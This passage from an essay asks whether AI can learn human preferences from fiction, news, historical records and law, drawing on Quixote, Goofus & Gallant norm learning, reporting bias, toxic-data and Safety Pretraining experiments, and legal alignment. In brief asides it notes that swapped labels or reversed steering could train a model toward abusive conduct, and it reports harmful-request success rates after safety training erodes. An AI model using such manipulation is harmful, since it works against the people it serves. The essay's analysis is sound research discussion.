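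*Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) describes a companion experiment that used real stories. Online workers wrote 60 accounts of how they thought a bank robbery would go, using simple sentences and two named characters, John the robber and Sally the bank teller. The simulated world allowed 97 actions. This time Harrison and Riedl also ran the agent without stories. When they rewarded it for reaching any ending, the police turned up at once and arrested John before he had taken anything. When they rewarded it for John's escape with the money, he walked in, emptied the till and left without dealing with anyone.

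When the researchers based the agent's rewards on the stories and matched events to actions by hand, the agent acted out a robbery like the ones the workers had described. Automatic matching also worked when a sentence and an action had to resemble each other closely. With a looser standard, the agent could earn rewards for many different events by having John show Sally his gun.

Harrison and Riedl counted a run as a success if it matched one of the plots. By that measure, the same method produces an honest customer in the pharmacy and an armed robber in the bank. Quixote learns how people think an occasion usually goes, which is a good guide to conduct on a trip to the pharmacy but a terrible one in a robbery. Georgia Tech's announcement, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), says that Quixote earns rewards for acting like the protagonist, but in the bank story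 the protagonist is John, the robber. A forum post with the same title quotes Riedl's careful statement that the system had not learned the lesson "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal".

The stories also differed from most fiction in that people wrote them for a machine. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), Riedl said that people who tell a computer even a very simple story "tend to tell the computer what should happen". Such stories are close to instructions, so they are much easier to learn from than novels but provide little evidence of what a machine could learn from books that already exist.

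When the interviewer objected that television would teach a robot that life is all shooting, Riedl answered that machine learning picks up whatever is most common, and that antiheroes are a small minority of what a society produces. This is hard to reconcile with his own point that stories worth telling are outliers. For example, murder is common on television because it is rare and terrible in most viewers' lives.

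### A comic strip with the answers marked

A few years later, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, including Riedl and Harrison, used stories published for human readers in *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019). The stories came from *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Gallant always does the proper thing and Goofus the improper thing, so every sentence comes with a label. The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the characters' names with pronouns. They trained several programs on half of the sentences and tested them on the rest.

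The best program, a version of the language model BERT, matched the comic's judgments 90.8 percent of the time, compared with 81.8 percent for twenty human raters. BERT was trained on hundreds of sentences from the strip, so its higher score may be due as much to familiarity with the writers' habits as to any understanding of manners.

The researchers then tested the programs on other fiction, with no further training. One test used *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of plots for writers, and another used fans' plot summaries of science fiction such as *Star Wars* and *Doctor Who*. BERT scored 74.1 percent on *Plotto*, but the paper's other figures imply that about three-quarters of the *Plotto* sentences had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have scored just as well. BERT's answers did correlate with the labels, which a constant answer would not, but the correlation was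 weak, at 0.34. On science fiction the best program scored 73.1 percent, while always giving the more common label would have scored about 63. With some training on the new material, the best scores rose to 83.8 percent on *Plotto* and 87.4 percent on science fiction.

These tests left out much of what makes fiction difficult. The researchers removed 562 of *Plotto*'s 1,462 plots because the book contains overtly racist and misogynistic ones, and they dropped sentences on which the raters disagreed too much. They also asked raters to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, but bad behaviour can be unsurprising, as a burglary is in a crime story.

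Frazier and colleagues point out that anyone who swapped the labels could train a program to favour bad conduct. This is a practical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation, in which the same behaviour fits the opposite preferences. In the *Highlights* strip, it is obvious that Gallant is the boy to copy, but most novels don't make it so clear which characters to imitate. The strip is American, and the researchers say their programs reflect American norms.

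Today's language models can follow the plot of a long novel and explain its irony, which removes many of the technical obstacles that Quixote faced. But better comprehension doesn't settle how a made-up event should count as evidence of what people want.

### Why people enjoy what they would hate to live through

*Plotto* sums up its theory of storytelling as "Purpose, opposed by obstacle, yields conflict". A novel without conflict would be dull, so fiction contains far more betrayal, danger and grief than its readers would choose for their own lives.

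Russell defined preferences by asking which of two filmed lives you would rather have. If he had asked which film you would rather watch, you might well have picked one about a shipwreck, even though you wouldn't want to live through it. Box-office figures and library loans record which stories people like to watch or read, so a machine that used them as evidence of how people want to live would make a serious mistake. Genre makes this worse because each genre has its own conventions about which behavior is rewarded. Audiences at a heist film, for example, hope the thieves will get away, but they don't want to be robbed themselves.

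Crime plots only work because readers don't want crime in real life. Readers would have no reason to follow a detective for 300 pages if they didn't think murder mattered. Writers of heist films often make the victim a gangster or a heartless casino owner, which they wouldn't need to do if audiences had no objection to theft. So a machine should infer what readers would have to want for a scene to have its intended effect, and consider what the writer could have written for readers who wanted something else. Jeon and colleagues' method of considering the alternatives suits this well, although the machine has to know the genre before it can list them.

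Readers will accept a dragon or a time machine in a story without complaint. But if the narrator says that a landlord was right to let his tenants' children freeze because the coal was his, most readers will decide that the narrator is monstrous, and few will accept that the landlord was right in the story. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. It counts against the idea that an author can make anything true in a story, and *How to Defend Realism about Impossible Fiction* (Ho, 2026) argues that puzzles about what authors can make true count against a strong version of that idea. If imaginative resistance does limit what authors can make true, they have less freedom to invent values than to invent facts, and a fantasy novel may be better evidence about its readers' morals than about their world.

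This evidence is limited because the values an author relies on are those of the expected audience, who may be few and unusual. Some authors also write to change their readers' minds. In *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852), Harriet Beecher Stowe has an enslaved mother flee across a frozen river because her owner has sold her small son. Stowe wrote the book because she could not count on readers to oppose slavery, but she could count on them to feel for a mother who might lose her child. A machine that attributed all of Stowe's opinions to her readers would have been wrong about many of those readers.

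Novels can also teach general lessons, such as the one in *A Christmas Carol* that greed leads to unhappiness. Lewis thought readers could gain knowledge this way, because experience has already given them plenty of evidence about greed, and a story may state a conclusion they had never drawn from it. He warned that if their evidence is misleading, a story can just as easily persuade them of something false. A machine that has only read about greed would have to check Dickens against other texts, some of which are not independent evidence because their writers learned about greed from Dickens.

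### When nobody marks which texts are fiction

All this assumes that the machine knows it is reading fiction. Stokke (2025), in *Fiction as a defeater*, explains why this matters. A. S. Byatt's novel *The Children's Book* states that the Fabian Society, a British socialist group, branched out of an older society in 1884. This is true, and Byatt relied on historical evidence for it. Stokke argues that someone who reads it in the novel and has no other evidence still isn't justified in believing it, because novelists are free to make things up. Another novel, for example, makes Abraham Lincoln a vampire hunter. Readers need further evidence to overcome this doubt, such as learning that Byatt's book is a carefully researched historical novel.

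A reader who doesn't know that a text is fiction has no reason to doubt it as evidence of what people prefer. Suppose a machine thinks there is a 50 percent chance that people in a certain society generally value revenge above security, and then finds a page about a widow there who spends her savings on revenge. Suppose also that such pages are four times as common in honest reports if people do have that preference than if they don't, but equally common in novels either way, because revenge makes a good plot anywhere. The machine should move to 80 percent if the page is from a report and stay at 50 percent if it is from a novel.

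When a text isn't labeled as fiction or fact, how much a machine should infer from it depends on how much of the collection is fiction. If half the texts are novels, and novels contain such pages as often as reports from a vengeful society do, one page should raise the probability that the society is vengeful to about 62 percent. A machine that took every text for a report would assign 80 percent after one page and 99.9 percent after five, even though novelists might have made up all five. A machine that took a true account of cruelty for a horror story would make the opposite mistake and ignore a real victim.

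Many texts carry signs of whether they are fiction, such as a title page or the words "once upon a time". These can disappear when someone copies a passage to a website, and some writers leave them out on purpose. An anonymous post about a vindictive landlord may be true, exaggerated or invented to win sympathy, and human readers often can't tell which. A language model might also treat stories about evil machines as descriptions of how systems like itself behave.

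Not knowing whether a story is fiction matters less when we use it as evidence about its readers. If the writer explains that a widow had no children to provide for and that the courts had turned her away twice, the writer expected readers to think she needed an excuse for what she did, whether or not she existed.

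## Does a record full of wrongdoing mislead the reader?

Novelists write about villains because plots need them, but true accounts are full of wrongdoing too. Newspapers, court reports and letters of complaint describe far more murder, fraud and betrayal than most people encounter in a lifetime. A machine that read all of them might conclude that people usually treat one another badly, or even like doing so.

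### Why text mentions murder more than breathing

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, compared how often people do things with how often they write about them. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". A program that treated these counts as a measure of how often things happen would estimate that murder is nearly four times as common as breathing.

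As they do in stories, people leave out what their readers already know and report what will interest those readers. The United States had 83 plane crashes in 2006 and more than 101,000 motorcycle crashes, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. Good news can be over-reported too. "Won the race" appeared over six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners.

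Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) found a similar pattern in American news from 2023. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56 percent of deaths from the 15 causes it examined, but only 7 percent of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths. Terrorism killed 16 people in the country that year, and its share of the coverage was over 18,000 times its share of the deaths. Coverage in the Washington Post and Fox News was divided in much the same way, so a machine could not correct the bias by reading news outlets with different politics.

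Suppose the people of a town make 100,000 promises and break 1 in 100. Someone writes about a broken promise with probability 0.2 and about a kept one with probability 0.001, because kept promises are rarely news. The townspeople will then have written about 200 of the 1,000 broken promises and 99 of the 99,000 kept ones. About 67 percent of the promises in the record are broken, even though the townspeople keep 99 percent of their promises.

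A reader who knew both probabilities could correct for the distortion. In the town, the ratio of broken to kept promises is 1 to 99. People are 200 times as likely to write about a broken promise as about a kept one, so the ratio in the papers is 200 to 99, or about 2 to 1. But the papers show only this final ratio. If people in another town broke half their promises and were twice as likely to write about the broken ones, their papers would show almost the same proportions. This is another failure of identifiability, and reading more papers of the same kind would not solve it.

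Frequency in the record does not measure approval either. Suppose people in a third town also break 1 promise in 100, but mind so little that they write about a broken one with probability 0.02. Their papers will describe 20 broken promises and 99 kept ones, so only 17 percent of the promises in the record are broken. A machine that treated frequent mention as approval would infer that people in the first town like broken promises more than people in the third, when in fact they write about them more because they mind more. The opposite rule, that people dislike whatever they often mention, would also fail, because people often write about victories in races.

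This selection makes the counts unreliable, but it can still be evidence of what people value. Gordon and Van Durme point out that people report what matters to them even when it isn't surprising. An account of a forest fire gives the number of homes destroyed and people killed, but rarely the number of chipmunks. A machine could learn from this that people care more about homes than chipmunks, even without data on how many of either had burned.

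### Do language models correct for it?

Early language models exaggerated rare events even more than the word counts did. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, had BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 complete sentences such as "The person is ...", then compared the results with published statistics on how often people do various things. The models estimated the frequency of blinking and eating better than the word counts did, but overestimated the frequency of dying by more. One version of GPT-2 continued a prompt about a man turning on a faucet with "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere". *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that models are poor at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones partly because writers describe so many unlikely ones.

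Larger models have overcome some of this bias. Books mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, and RoBERTa ranked green first as the colour of most bananas. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger models on 198 objects with one typical colour. Counting which colour words appeared next to each object in Google Books gave the right answer 44 percent of the time. The largest version of GPT-3, given five worked examples, was right 82 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned how people use words such as "most", which would help them tell a general claim from a remark about one unusual example.

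Colours may be an easy case, because people mention them often. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) studied image captions, which usually leave out where things are, how many there are and what is missing from the picture. It estimates that only 0.1 percent of the captions in one large web collection described a spatial relation visible in the image. More data, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not make up for these omissions in the models it tested, many of which are now old. Asking people specifically to describe such things did help. If people rarely write about kept promises, a machine might likewise learn more by asking people about them than by reading more text.

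A model could also correct for reporting bias by using what it knows about how common things are. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested models' knowledge of statistics on Americans' incomes, health, drug use and crime. A score of 0 meant a model did no better than treating every answer as equally likely, and 100 meant its answers were statistically indistinguishable from the real data. On the simpler questions, the best average score was 41 when the models stated probabilities directly, and 22 when the researchers inferred the probabilities from the models' answers about individuals. Plečko and colleagues do not attribute these scores to reporting bias, and models have improved greatly since GPT-4.1, one of the newest they tested. A model can also look up the murder rate, but not the rate at which people break promises to their friends,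 because nobody publishes it.

### Russell's reply

In *Human Compatible*, Russell responds to the worry about bad behaviour by saying that a machine has no more reason to copy the people it studies than criminologists have to become criminals. His example is an official who demands bribes for building permits because his salary won't pay for his children to go to university. The machine should learn that he badly wants his children to be educated, and look for ways to help him that don't make other people worse off. This reply does not depend on correct counts of bad behaviour.

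Russell does not connect this official to his remark, about a page later, that the written record is full of people being upset about what others do, but the two points complement each other. The official's conduct is evidence of what he wants for his children, and the anger of the people who paid him is evidence of what they want from officials. The machine can learn from both without treating bribery as normal or acceptable.

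Suppose that in the invented towns, 80 percent of reports of broken promises include a reproach if people generally mind broken promises, and 10 percent do if people generally don't. A machine that starts by treating both possibilities as equally likely should assign an 89 percent probability to people minding after it reads one report with a reproach. It can calculate this without knowing how many kept promises went unreported.

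However, the record of reactions is also biased. Someone furious about a broken promise is more likely to write about it than someone who shrugs it off, so the record will exaggerate how much the typical person minds. People also get upset about harmless things, such as a daughter's choice of husband. A father's angry letter about the marriage shows what he wanted, but the machine also has to consider what his daughter wanted.

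### When nobody in the record objects

Writers have often described terrible wrongs without disapproval because they and their readers accepted them. Suppose a machine reads the account book of a merchant in Jamaica in 1780, which lists the price of a woman directly after the price of twelve barrels of nails, without comment. The machine could correctly infer that the buyer wanted her labour and the merchant wanted the money, but it would learn nothing about the wishes of the woman, who had the most to lose.

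The merchant left out any comment because the sale was ordinary to him. Silence about a practice may mean that it hurt nobody, or that the people it hurt could not write or did not dare to. A machine that treats the absence of complaints as evidence of consent will therefore classify slavery as acceptable wherever it was thoroughly established. Writers today may be just as untroubled by something that later readers will condemn.

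Russell's approach does offer a solution, because the machine is supposed to serve everyone's preferences, whether or not a writer at the time defended them. It could learn from other texts how people feel about captivity and about losing their children, and infer that the woman did not want to be sold. But its designers would have to ensure that it counted her as a person whose wishes mattered, because the account book lists her as stock.

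The merchant's other papers might provide more direct evidence. Gordon and Van Durme recommend looking for what a sentence takes for granted. "Both my legs hurt", for example, implies that people normally have two legs, though few writers would bother to say so. Similarly, a bill for shackles and a night watchman implies that the captives would leave if they could. American newspapers printed notices offering rewards for people who had escaped from slavery. The slaveholder is the one complaining in these notices, so a machine that sided with whoever complained would side with him. The escape is much better evidence, because someone chose it at great risk.

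Such indirect reading was hard for early language models. Shwartz and Choi tried to improve the models' predictions with sentences of the form "this happened, yet surprisingly that did not", which reveal what people normally expect. These usually made the predictions worse, because the models handled negation badly. Today's models read much better, but something must still prompt them to infer what the captives wanted when the merchant's papers don't mention it.

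### Texts that praise cruelty

Some writers boast of cruelty. The Assyrian king Ashurnasirpal II wrote in his inscriptions that he had flayed rebel nobles. If we treat the boast as a move in a game, as Russell advises, it was probably meant to frighten other potential rebels. It could only frighten readers who dreaded being flayed, so it is good evidence that people wanted to avoid this, whatever the king felt about it.

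This explanation doesn't cover people who simply enjoy cruelty. A man who posts a joke about a stranger's suicide may want nothing more than to amuse others who find it funny. With the corrupt official, the machine could separate a decent aim from a bad way of pursuing it, but here the harm is the aim. Russell makes an exception for people who actively prefer others' suffering, saying that machines may need to treat them differently. Reading more cruel jokes might help a machine recognise these people, but its designers would still have to decide how much weight to give their wishes.

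### What happened when researchers added toxic text

Developers often filter hateful and abusive text out of pretraining data, on the reasonable assumption that a model will reproduce what it is trained on. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this practice. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small language model, on the same filtered web text and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5. The amount of clean text stayed the same, so any difference between the models could not be due to a lack of it.

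Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell toxic from harmless passages using the models' internal activity. On average, the probes were slightly more accurate for the model trained with 25 percent 4chan text than for the one trained with none, and more parts of that model gave especially accurate results. This suggests that training on more toxic text helped the model represent toxicity more clearly and with less overlap with unrelated concepts.

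A clearer representation should make toxicity easier to suppress. To test this, Li and colleagues used steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the pattern associated with toxicity while it is writing. An automatic rating tool then scored the models' writing from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic text. These are the scores on one set of prompts:

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10 percent 4chan text |
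|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model without steering, but much less toxic with it. Strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the 4chan model. Weak steering gives a better comparison because it did little damage to the 4chan model's predictions and still left it less toxic than the clean model was under strong steering.

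The steered models were least toxic with 10 percent 4chan text. With more, they became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the clean model. The benefit also depended on the method used after the initial training. When Li and colleagues trained the models on good example answers instead of steering them, adding 10 percent 4chan text lowered the toxicity score only from 39.3 to 37.6. When they used a method that trains a model to prefer better answers over worse ones, adding the same amount lowered the score from 38.9 to 27.5.

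These models had only about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, and leading models are far larger. The experiment also measured only toxicity, which is mainly about offensive language, so a polite bill of sale for a child would probably score as harmless. Someone who wanted abusive text could presumably steer the same model toward it.

### Rewriting harmful text

Another approach is to keep the subject of a harmful text but add an explanation of why it is harmful. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used classifiers to rate web pages for safety, then had a language model rewrite many of the worse ones as lessons, conversations and other educational material. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures and then gave them all the usual safety training. Finally, they trained the models on ordinary maths problems, which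 tends to wear away safety training, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 percent |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8 percent |
| With rewritten harmful text added | 33.6 percent |
| With refusals of harmful requests also added | 25.1 percent |
| With moral lessons also added | 20.0 percent |

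Removing everything but the safest text made the model slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues think this is because it had never seen unsafe material and so had not learned how to respond to it. Rewritten text helped, but more than half of the improvement from 43.8 to 20.0 percent came from the refusals and moral lessons, which taught the model directly what to do. Context therefore explains only part of the improvement. Whether a model complies with harmful requests is also different from whether it understands what people want.

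One of their examples resembles the merchant's account book. A web page describes a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The page shows no disapproval and ends with a notice that there are no comments to display. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of American history connected to racism.

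The rewrite makes the moral point that the page leaves out, and a model that reads it is less likely to take the postcard for an ordinary souvenir. But that judgement comes from the rewriting model and the people who wrote its instructions. The opening of the conversation also omits Duluth, the date and the souvenir trade. It says the victims hung from trees, though the original page never mentions trees and the mob in Duluth used a lamp post. For a machine trying to learn what Americans wanted in 1920, the fact that people bought these postcards is important evidence, and the rewrite replaces it with a kind parent.

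### Removing harm or keeping its context

Filtering wrongdoing out of the record also removes the objections to it. If someone deleted every report of a broken promise from the first town's papers, 99 reports of kept promises would remain, and a machine could no longer learn from them that people ever break promises, or that anyone minds when they do. A filter that rejects descriptions of torture may also reject the testimony of survivors, who have more to say about why torture is wrong than almost anyone else.

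Li's and Maini's results both suggest that the cleanest data may not produce the best-behaved model after later training. The results come from small models and do not show how much harmful material a large one needs. Some material is also easy to justify removing, such as instructions for making nerve gas. These reveal very little about what people want, and neither experiment suggests that a model needs them.

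For learning about preferences, keeping the original text and attaching its context is generally better than rewriting it. The context could include the date, the writer, the intended readers and any replies. Maini and colleagues tried a simple version of this by inserting a warning marker into harmful passages during pretraining. They combined the marker with the rewritten text, refusals and lessons, and a method for steering the model away from anything likely to bring up the marker. This combination reduced the success rate of harmful requests to about 8 percent. The rate was about 30 percent when they introduced the marker only in later training.

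A warning marker works only if the classifier recognises the harm, and the merchant's account book contains no abusive language to detect. A machine reading the book needs context from another document, such as a newspaper notice offering a reward for the woman's return.

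## What do laws, court records and histories add?

Laws look like better evidence of what people want than novels do. A novelist can invent a theft with few consequences, but someone who writes a law against theft is usually deciding what will happen to real thieves. Assemblies argue over the wording of statutes for months, and people spend their savings on lawsuits. Many of these texts also settled a conflict between people with different wishes, such as a landlord and a tenant, and record who won.

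### Reading a ban twice

Hammurabi, king of Babylon, issued nearly 300 laws in the eighteenth century BCE. One of them, as translated in Liberty Fund's *The Code of Hammurabi*, ordered that a man who came to put out a fire in someone's house and stole from it should die in the same fire.

A reader can learn from this law that the king wanted such thefts stopped and thought enough people were tempted to make a law worthwhile. A king has no reason to ban something nobody wants to do, so the absence of a ban is hard to interpret. It may mean that nobody minded an act or that nobody wanted to do it.

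Lawmakers can also ban things that nobody has yet tried. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, mention that recent laws in California and New York refer to the risk of an AI system doing something that would be murder or theft if a human did it. These laws are evidence of what legislators fear, but they are not evidence that anyone is tempted to build such a system.

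Both readings can apply to the same person. Britain banned drivers from using hand-held phones in 2003, with a fine of £30. By 2017 the penalty was £200 and six points on the licence, which suggests that many drivers still wanted to use their phones. Many of them presumably also wanted other drivers to stay off theirs. The ban is evidence of the rule people want for everyone, even if their own phone calls are evidence that they want to break it.

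### Laws that bind people who never agreed to them

Hammurabi's laws also protected slavery. In Milestone Documents' *Code of Hammurabi*, anyone who hid a runaway slave or helped a slave leave through the main city gate faced death. Someone who caught a runaway in open country and brought him back earned two shekels of silver from the owner.

Slaves had no say in the Babylonian laws on runaways, but the laws are evidence that slaves tried to leave, as are the American newspaper notices about runaways. The laws also suggest that some free people were willing to help, and that the king didn't expect anyone to return runaways without a reward. A machine that read the code as a summary of what Babylonians wanted would miss this evidence.

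English law on dissection is similar. *A common law power to dissect*, a legal history, explains that the Murder Act of 1751 allowed courts to have murderers dissected after execution. This would have been pointless as a punishment unless people dreaded it, and most people at the time believed that the dead should have a decent Christian burial. The Anatomy Act of 1832 ended dissection as a punishment, but let whoever lawfully held a body send it to the anatomists. In practice that often meant the officials of a workhouse, where the poorest people died. A machine could learn from the 1832 act alone that surgeons needed bodies, but it would need the 1751 act to see how heavy a burden the later law put on the poor.

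### Do penalties measure how much people mind?

Legal penalties seem to offer a ready-made scale of how serious offences are. The psychologist Daniel Sznycer and the legal scholar Carlton Patrick tested whether people today would recognise that scale in ancient laws. Their participants, who had no legal training, were shown offences from the Laws of Eshnunna, a Mesopotamian code about 3,800 years old, and the Tang Code, a Chinese code about 1,400 years old. Without seeing the original penalties, some participants set fines for the offences and others set prison sentences.

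The more serious the participants thought an offence, the heavier the ancient penalty tended to be. *Intuitions about justice are a consistent part of human nature across cultures*, the two researchers' article in The Conversation, describes the match as substantial but imperfect and concludes that a shared human sense of justice shapes criminal law. But people who live together and own things might rank offences similarly because they face similar problems, so the match doesn't show that the ranking is innate. Either way, a machine could use penalties to learn roughly which wrongs people mind most.

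The scale failed badly for the killing of slaves. Under the Tang Code, a master who killed an innocent slave served a year of penal servitude or paid 20 *chin* of copper. Someone who beat a person to death in a brawl was strangled or paid 120 *chin*. The participants considered killing the slave very serious. The low penalty is good evidence that the lawmakers placed little value on a slave's life, but it is no evidence of how much slaves valued their own lives.

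In *Hammurabi in the genome*, Sznycer and Patrick excluded codes whose punishments, such as exile and burning, had no common measure. Even fines can mislead, because lawmakers may set them high when offenders are hard to catch. Suppose a thief expects to gain 10 shekels. If officials catch every thief, a fine of 11 is enough to make theft unprofitable. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to be more than 100, though people may mind the theft no more. Hammurabi may have punished theft at a fire so harshly because a thief could easily escape notice in the smoke.

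Small differences between penalties are also weak evidence of what people prefer. *Everyday Cyborgs*, a 2018 article, points out that the law usually punishes harm to people more severely than damage to property. But the maximum penalty for the mildest assault is the same as for the mildest criminal damage, a fine of 125 to 175 percent of the offender's weekly income. Most people would probably still rather have a stranger damage their property than hit them.

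Juries have sometimes refused to enforce the penalties set by law. Forging a one-pound note was once a capital crime in England, but *The Juridical Society, and the Criminal Responsibility of the Insane*, a Victorian article, reports that juries would not convict people who had plainly done it. They also acquitted people who had stolen trifling amounts from houses. A machine would infer from the statute that the English thought forgers should die, and from the verdicts that ordinary jurors thought this penalty far too harsh.

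Hammurabi's code may also be better evidence of how the king wanted people to see him than of what happened to thieves. *Exercise Codex Hammurabi Wiggermann*, a teaching text, dates the code's compilation to late in his 43-year reign, but he had already named his second year as king the "Year in which Hammurabi established justice in the land". Surviving Babylonian court records rarely mention the code, and historians disagree about whether judges applied it.

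### What judges explain and legislators leave out

Statutes often require people to take reasonable care without specifying how much. Judges have to decide, and they usually give reasons. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) cites the Washington State case *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which a young woman lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Her two eye doctors had not tested her for it, because the disease is rare in people under 40 and other doctors didn't test for it either.

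The court found the doctors negligent. It accepted that only about one person in 25,000 under 40 had the disease, but the test was cheap and harmless. If it had cost a dollar, testing everyone would have cost about $25,000 for each case found. The judges did not do this calculation, but their decision implies that protecting one patient's sight is worth at least that expense. This value can't be learned from the words "reasonable care" alone. A machine that only watched doctors at work would have concluded that the test wasn't worth giving.

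A dissent can reveal wishes that are not stated in the statute. In 1890 Louisiana required railways to provide "equal but separate" carriages for white and black passengers. A machine that read only those words might infer that both groups preferred to sit apart. When the US Supreme Court upheld the law in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in dissent that everyone knew the law's purpose was to keep black people out of carriages that white people used. But in the same dissent he described the Chinese as too different to become citizens, so a machine should not adopt all of his opinions.

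Judges also have to follow the wording of a law when it doesn't match what lawmakers wanted. In 2019 the High Court in London ruled that a driver who had filmed a crash on his phone had not broken the ban on using a hand-held phone while driving, because the ban covered only calls and other interactive communication. In 2022 the government extended the ban to filming. A machine that had only the judgment might infer that people didn't mind drivers filming.

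Court records are a skewed sample of disputes. Most disputes never reach a judge, because people settle, give up or can't afford a lawyer. Those that do are often close cases or involve somebody unusually stubborn. The files contain the words of many people who left no other writing, but witnesses were trying to win a case or stay out of prison, and a clerk may have tidied up what they said.

### The case for teaching machines the law

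In *Law Informs Code* (2022), John Nay, a researcher at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, makes the best-known argument for using law as a source of human values. He starts from the problem that nobody can list in advance what a machine should do in every situation. Legislators and the parties to contracts face the same problem, and they deal with it by using broad standards, such as reasonableness, which courts then apply to cases nobody foresaw.

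Nay also argues that democratic law is the most legitimate summary of a society's values that a computer could use. Researchers can run surveys, pay people to label situations as ethical or unethical, or rely on developers' own beliefs. None of these methods gives them an authoritative way to combine the views of people who disagree, but legislatures and courts do this all the time.

He built a system that turns court opinions into training examples. Each example describes a situation, an action and how the court regarded the action. In one case, a bank ran a retirement plan for its employees. The system labeled the court's view "unsure" for how the bank appointed and removed members of the plan's committee, and "negative" for its decision to add six of its own expensive, poorly performing funds. An AI system could learn from many such examples how to look after someone else's interests.

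The labels are easy to train on, but they leave out the judge's reasons, the most informative part of a judgment. A court may disapprove of an action because it was dishonest or because someone missed a deadline, and the label would be negative in either case. Court opinions also repeat each side's allegations, so the system has to avoid recording an accusation as a fact.

Boeglin suggests applying inverse reinforcement learning to judges. He says a machine can't learn what is ethical by watching people, because people often behave badly. But it might learn what is legal by watching judges, if we accept the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's controversial definition of law as a prediction of what courts will do. Under that definition, courts' decisions can't be mistaken about the law, so the machine avoids the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised of telling a person's mistakes from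 their wants. However, it learns only what judges will decide, and still has to work out whether anyone wanted those decisions.

In their survey, Kolt and colleagues call this field legal alignment and divide it into three approaches. Developers can train systems to follow the content of laws. They can borrow lawyers' methods for interpreting vague instructions. Or they can copy legal arrangements such as an agent's duty of loyalty to a client. Only the content of laws is direct evidence of what a society wants, but the methods of interpretation could help a machine understand what individuals want. For example, if a contract to move boxes doesn't mention a vase in the way, a court would assume that the customer wanted the vase left intact.

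### How far can law stand in for what people want?

Law covers only a small part of what people care about. It forbids a father to starve his children but doesn't require him to be kind to them. Kolt and colleagues therefore describe legal alignment as a lower bound for safe and ethical behaviour. Boeglin argues that most AI systems will act on behalf of someone, and can often follow that person's wishes where the law leaves a choice open. This is sensible, but the systems must then learn those wishes from another source.

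Boeglin suggests that public spending could show some of the positive values that bans leave out. For instance, governments subsidise local sports teams more readily than graffiti collectives, so a machine might infer that society values sport more. But the owners of sports teams may just be better at lobbying.

*Law's Image of the Human* observes that private law treats a worker and an employer as equals who freely agree to a contract, regardless of the employer's greater power. A machine that took an employment contract at face value would overestimate how much the worker liked its terms, much as it would overestimate how much the farmer liked trading barley for copper when he did so because soldiers were nearby.

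Nay concedes that law reflects political power and that many past legal decisions reflect prejudice, and he recommends selecting the training data carefully. But whoever selects it needs some standard for recognising prejudice, and can't simply take that standard from the decisions under review. Boeglin replies to such criticisms that people should reform unjust laws for everyone rather than give machines a separate set of rules. That is a reasonable argument about which rules a machine should obey, but it doesn't make an unjust law better evidence of what its victims want.

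The best reply to the objection about power is that a democratic vote counts each person once. Suppose 70 of a town's 100 residents want the bar to close at midnight, and each writes one letter to the newspaper about it. The other 30 want it to stay open and write ten letters each. About 81 percent of the letters will favour late opening, though 70 percent of the residents oppose it. A machine reading the letters could not count each resident once unless it had a record of who wrote them. But a vote doesn't show how strongly people feel, and the 30 may mind much more than the 70.

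This reply works only where people could vote, which excludes Hammurabi's code and most other laws in the historical record. Boeglin points out that even American democracy has a gerrymandered Congress and has had presidents who lost the national vote, though he thinks rival sources of values have weaker claims to legitimacy.

Laws also differ between societies, sometimes on basic questions. According to *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, in many societies with a custom of blood revenge, a dead man's family may take revenge even if the killing was an accident or self-defence. Boeglin suggests that developers could adapt AI systems to each country's laws, but he admits that some countries' laws discriminate by race, religion or sex. These differences are useful to a machine built only to learn what people want, as long as it doesn't assume that everyone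 in a country agrees with that country's laws.

Kolt and colleagues are firm that a well-aligned system would not obey laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They also worry that systems free to choose which laws to follow could undermine the rule of law, and they suggest international human rights as a possible guide. Those rights help in extreme cases but are less useful for one of their own examples, a tax that subtly harms a minority with no political influence.

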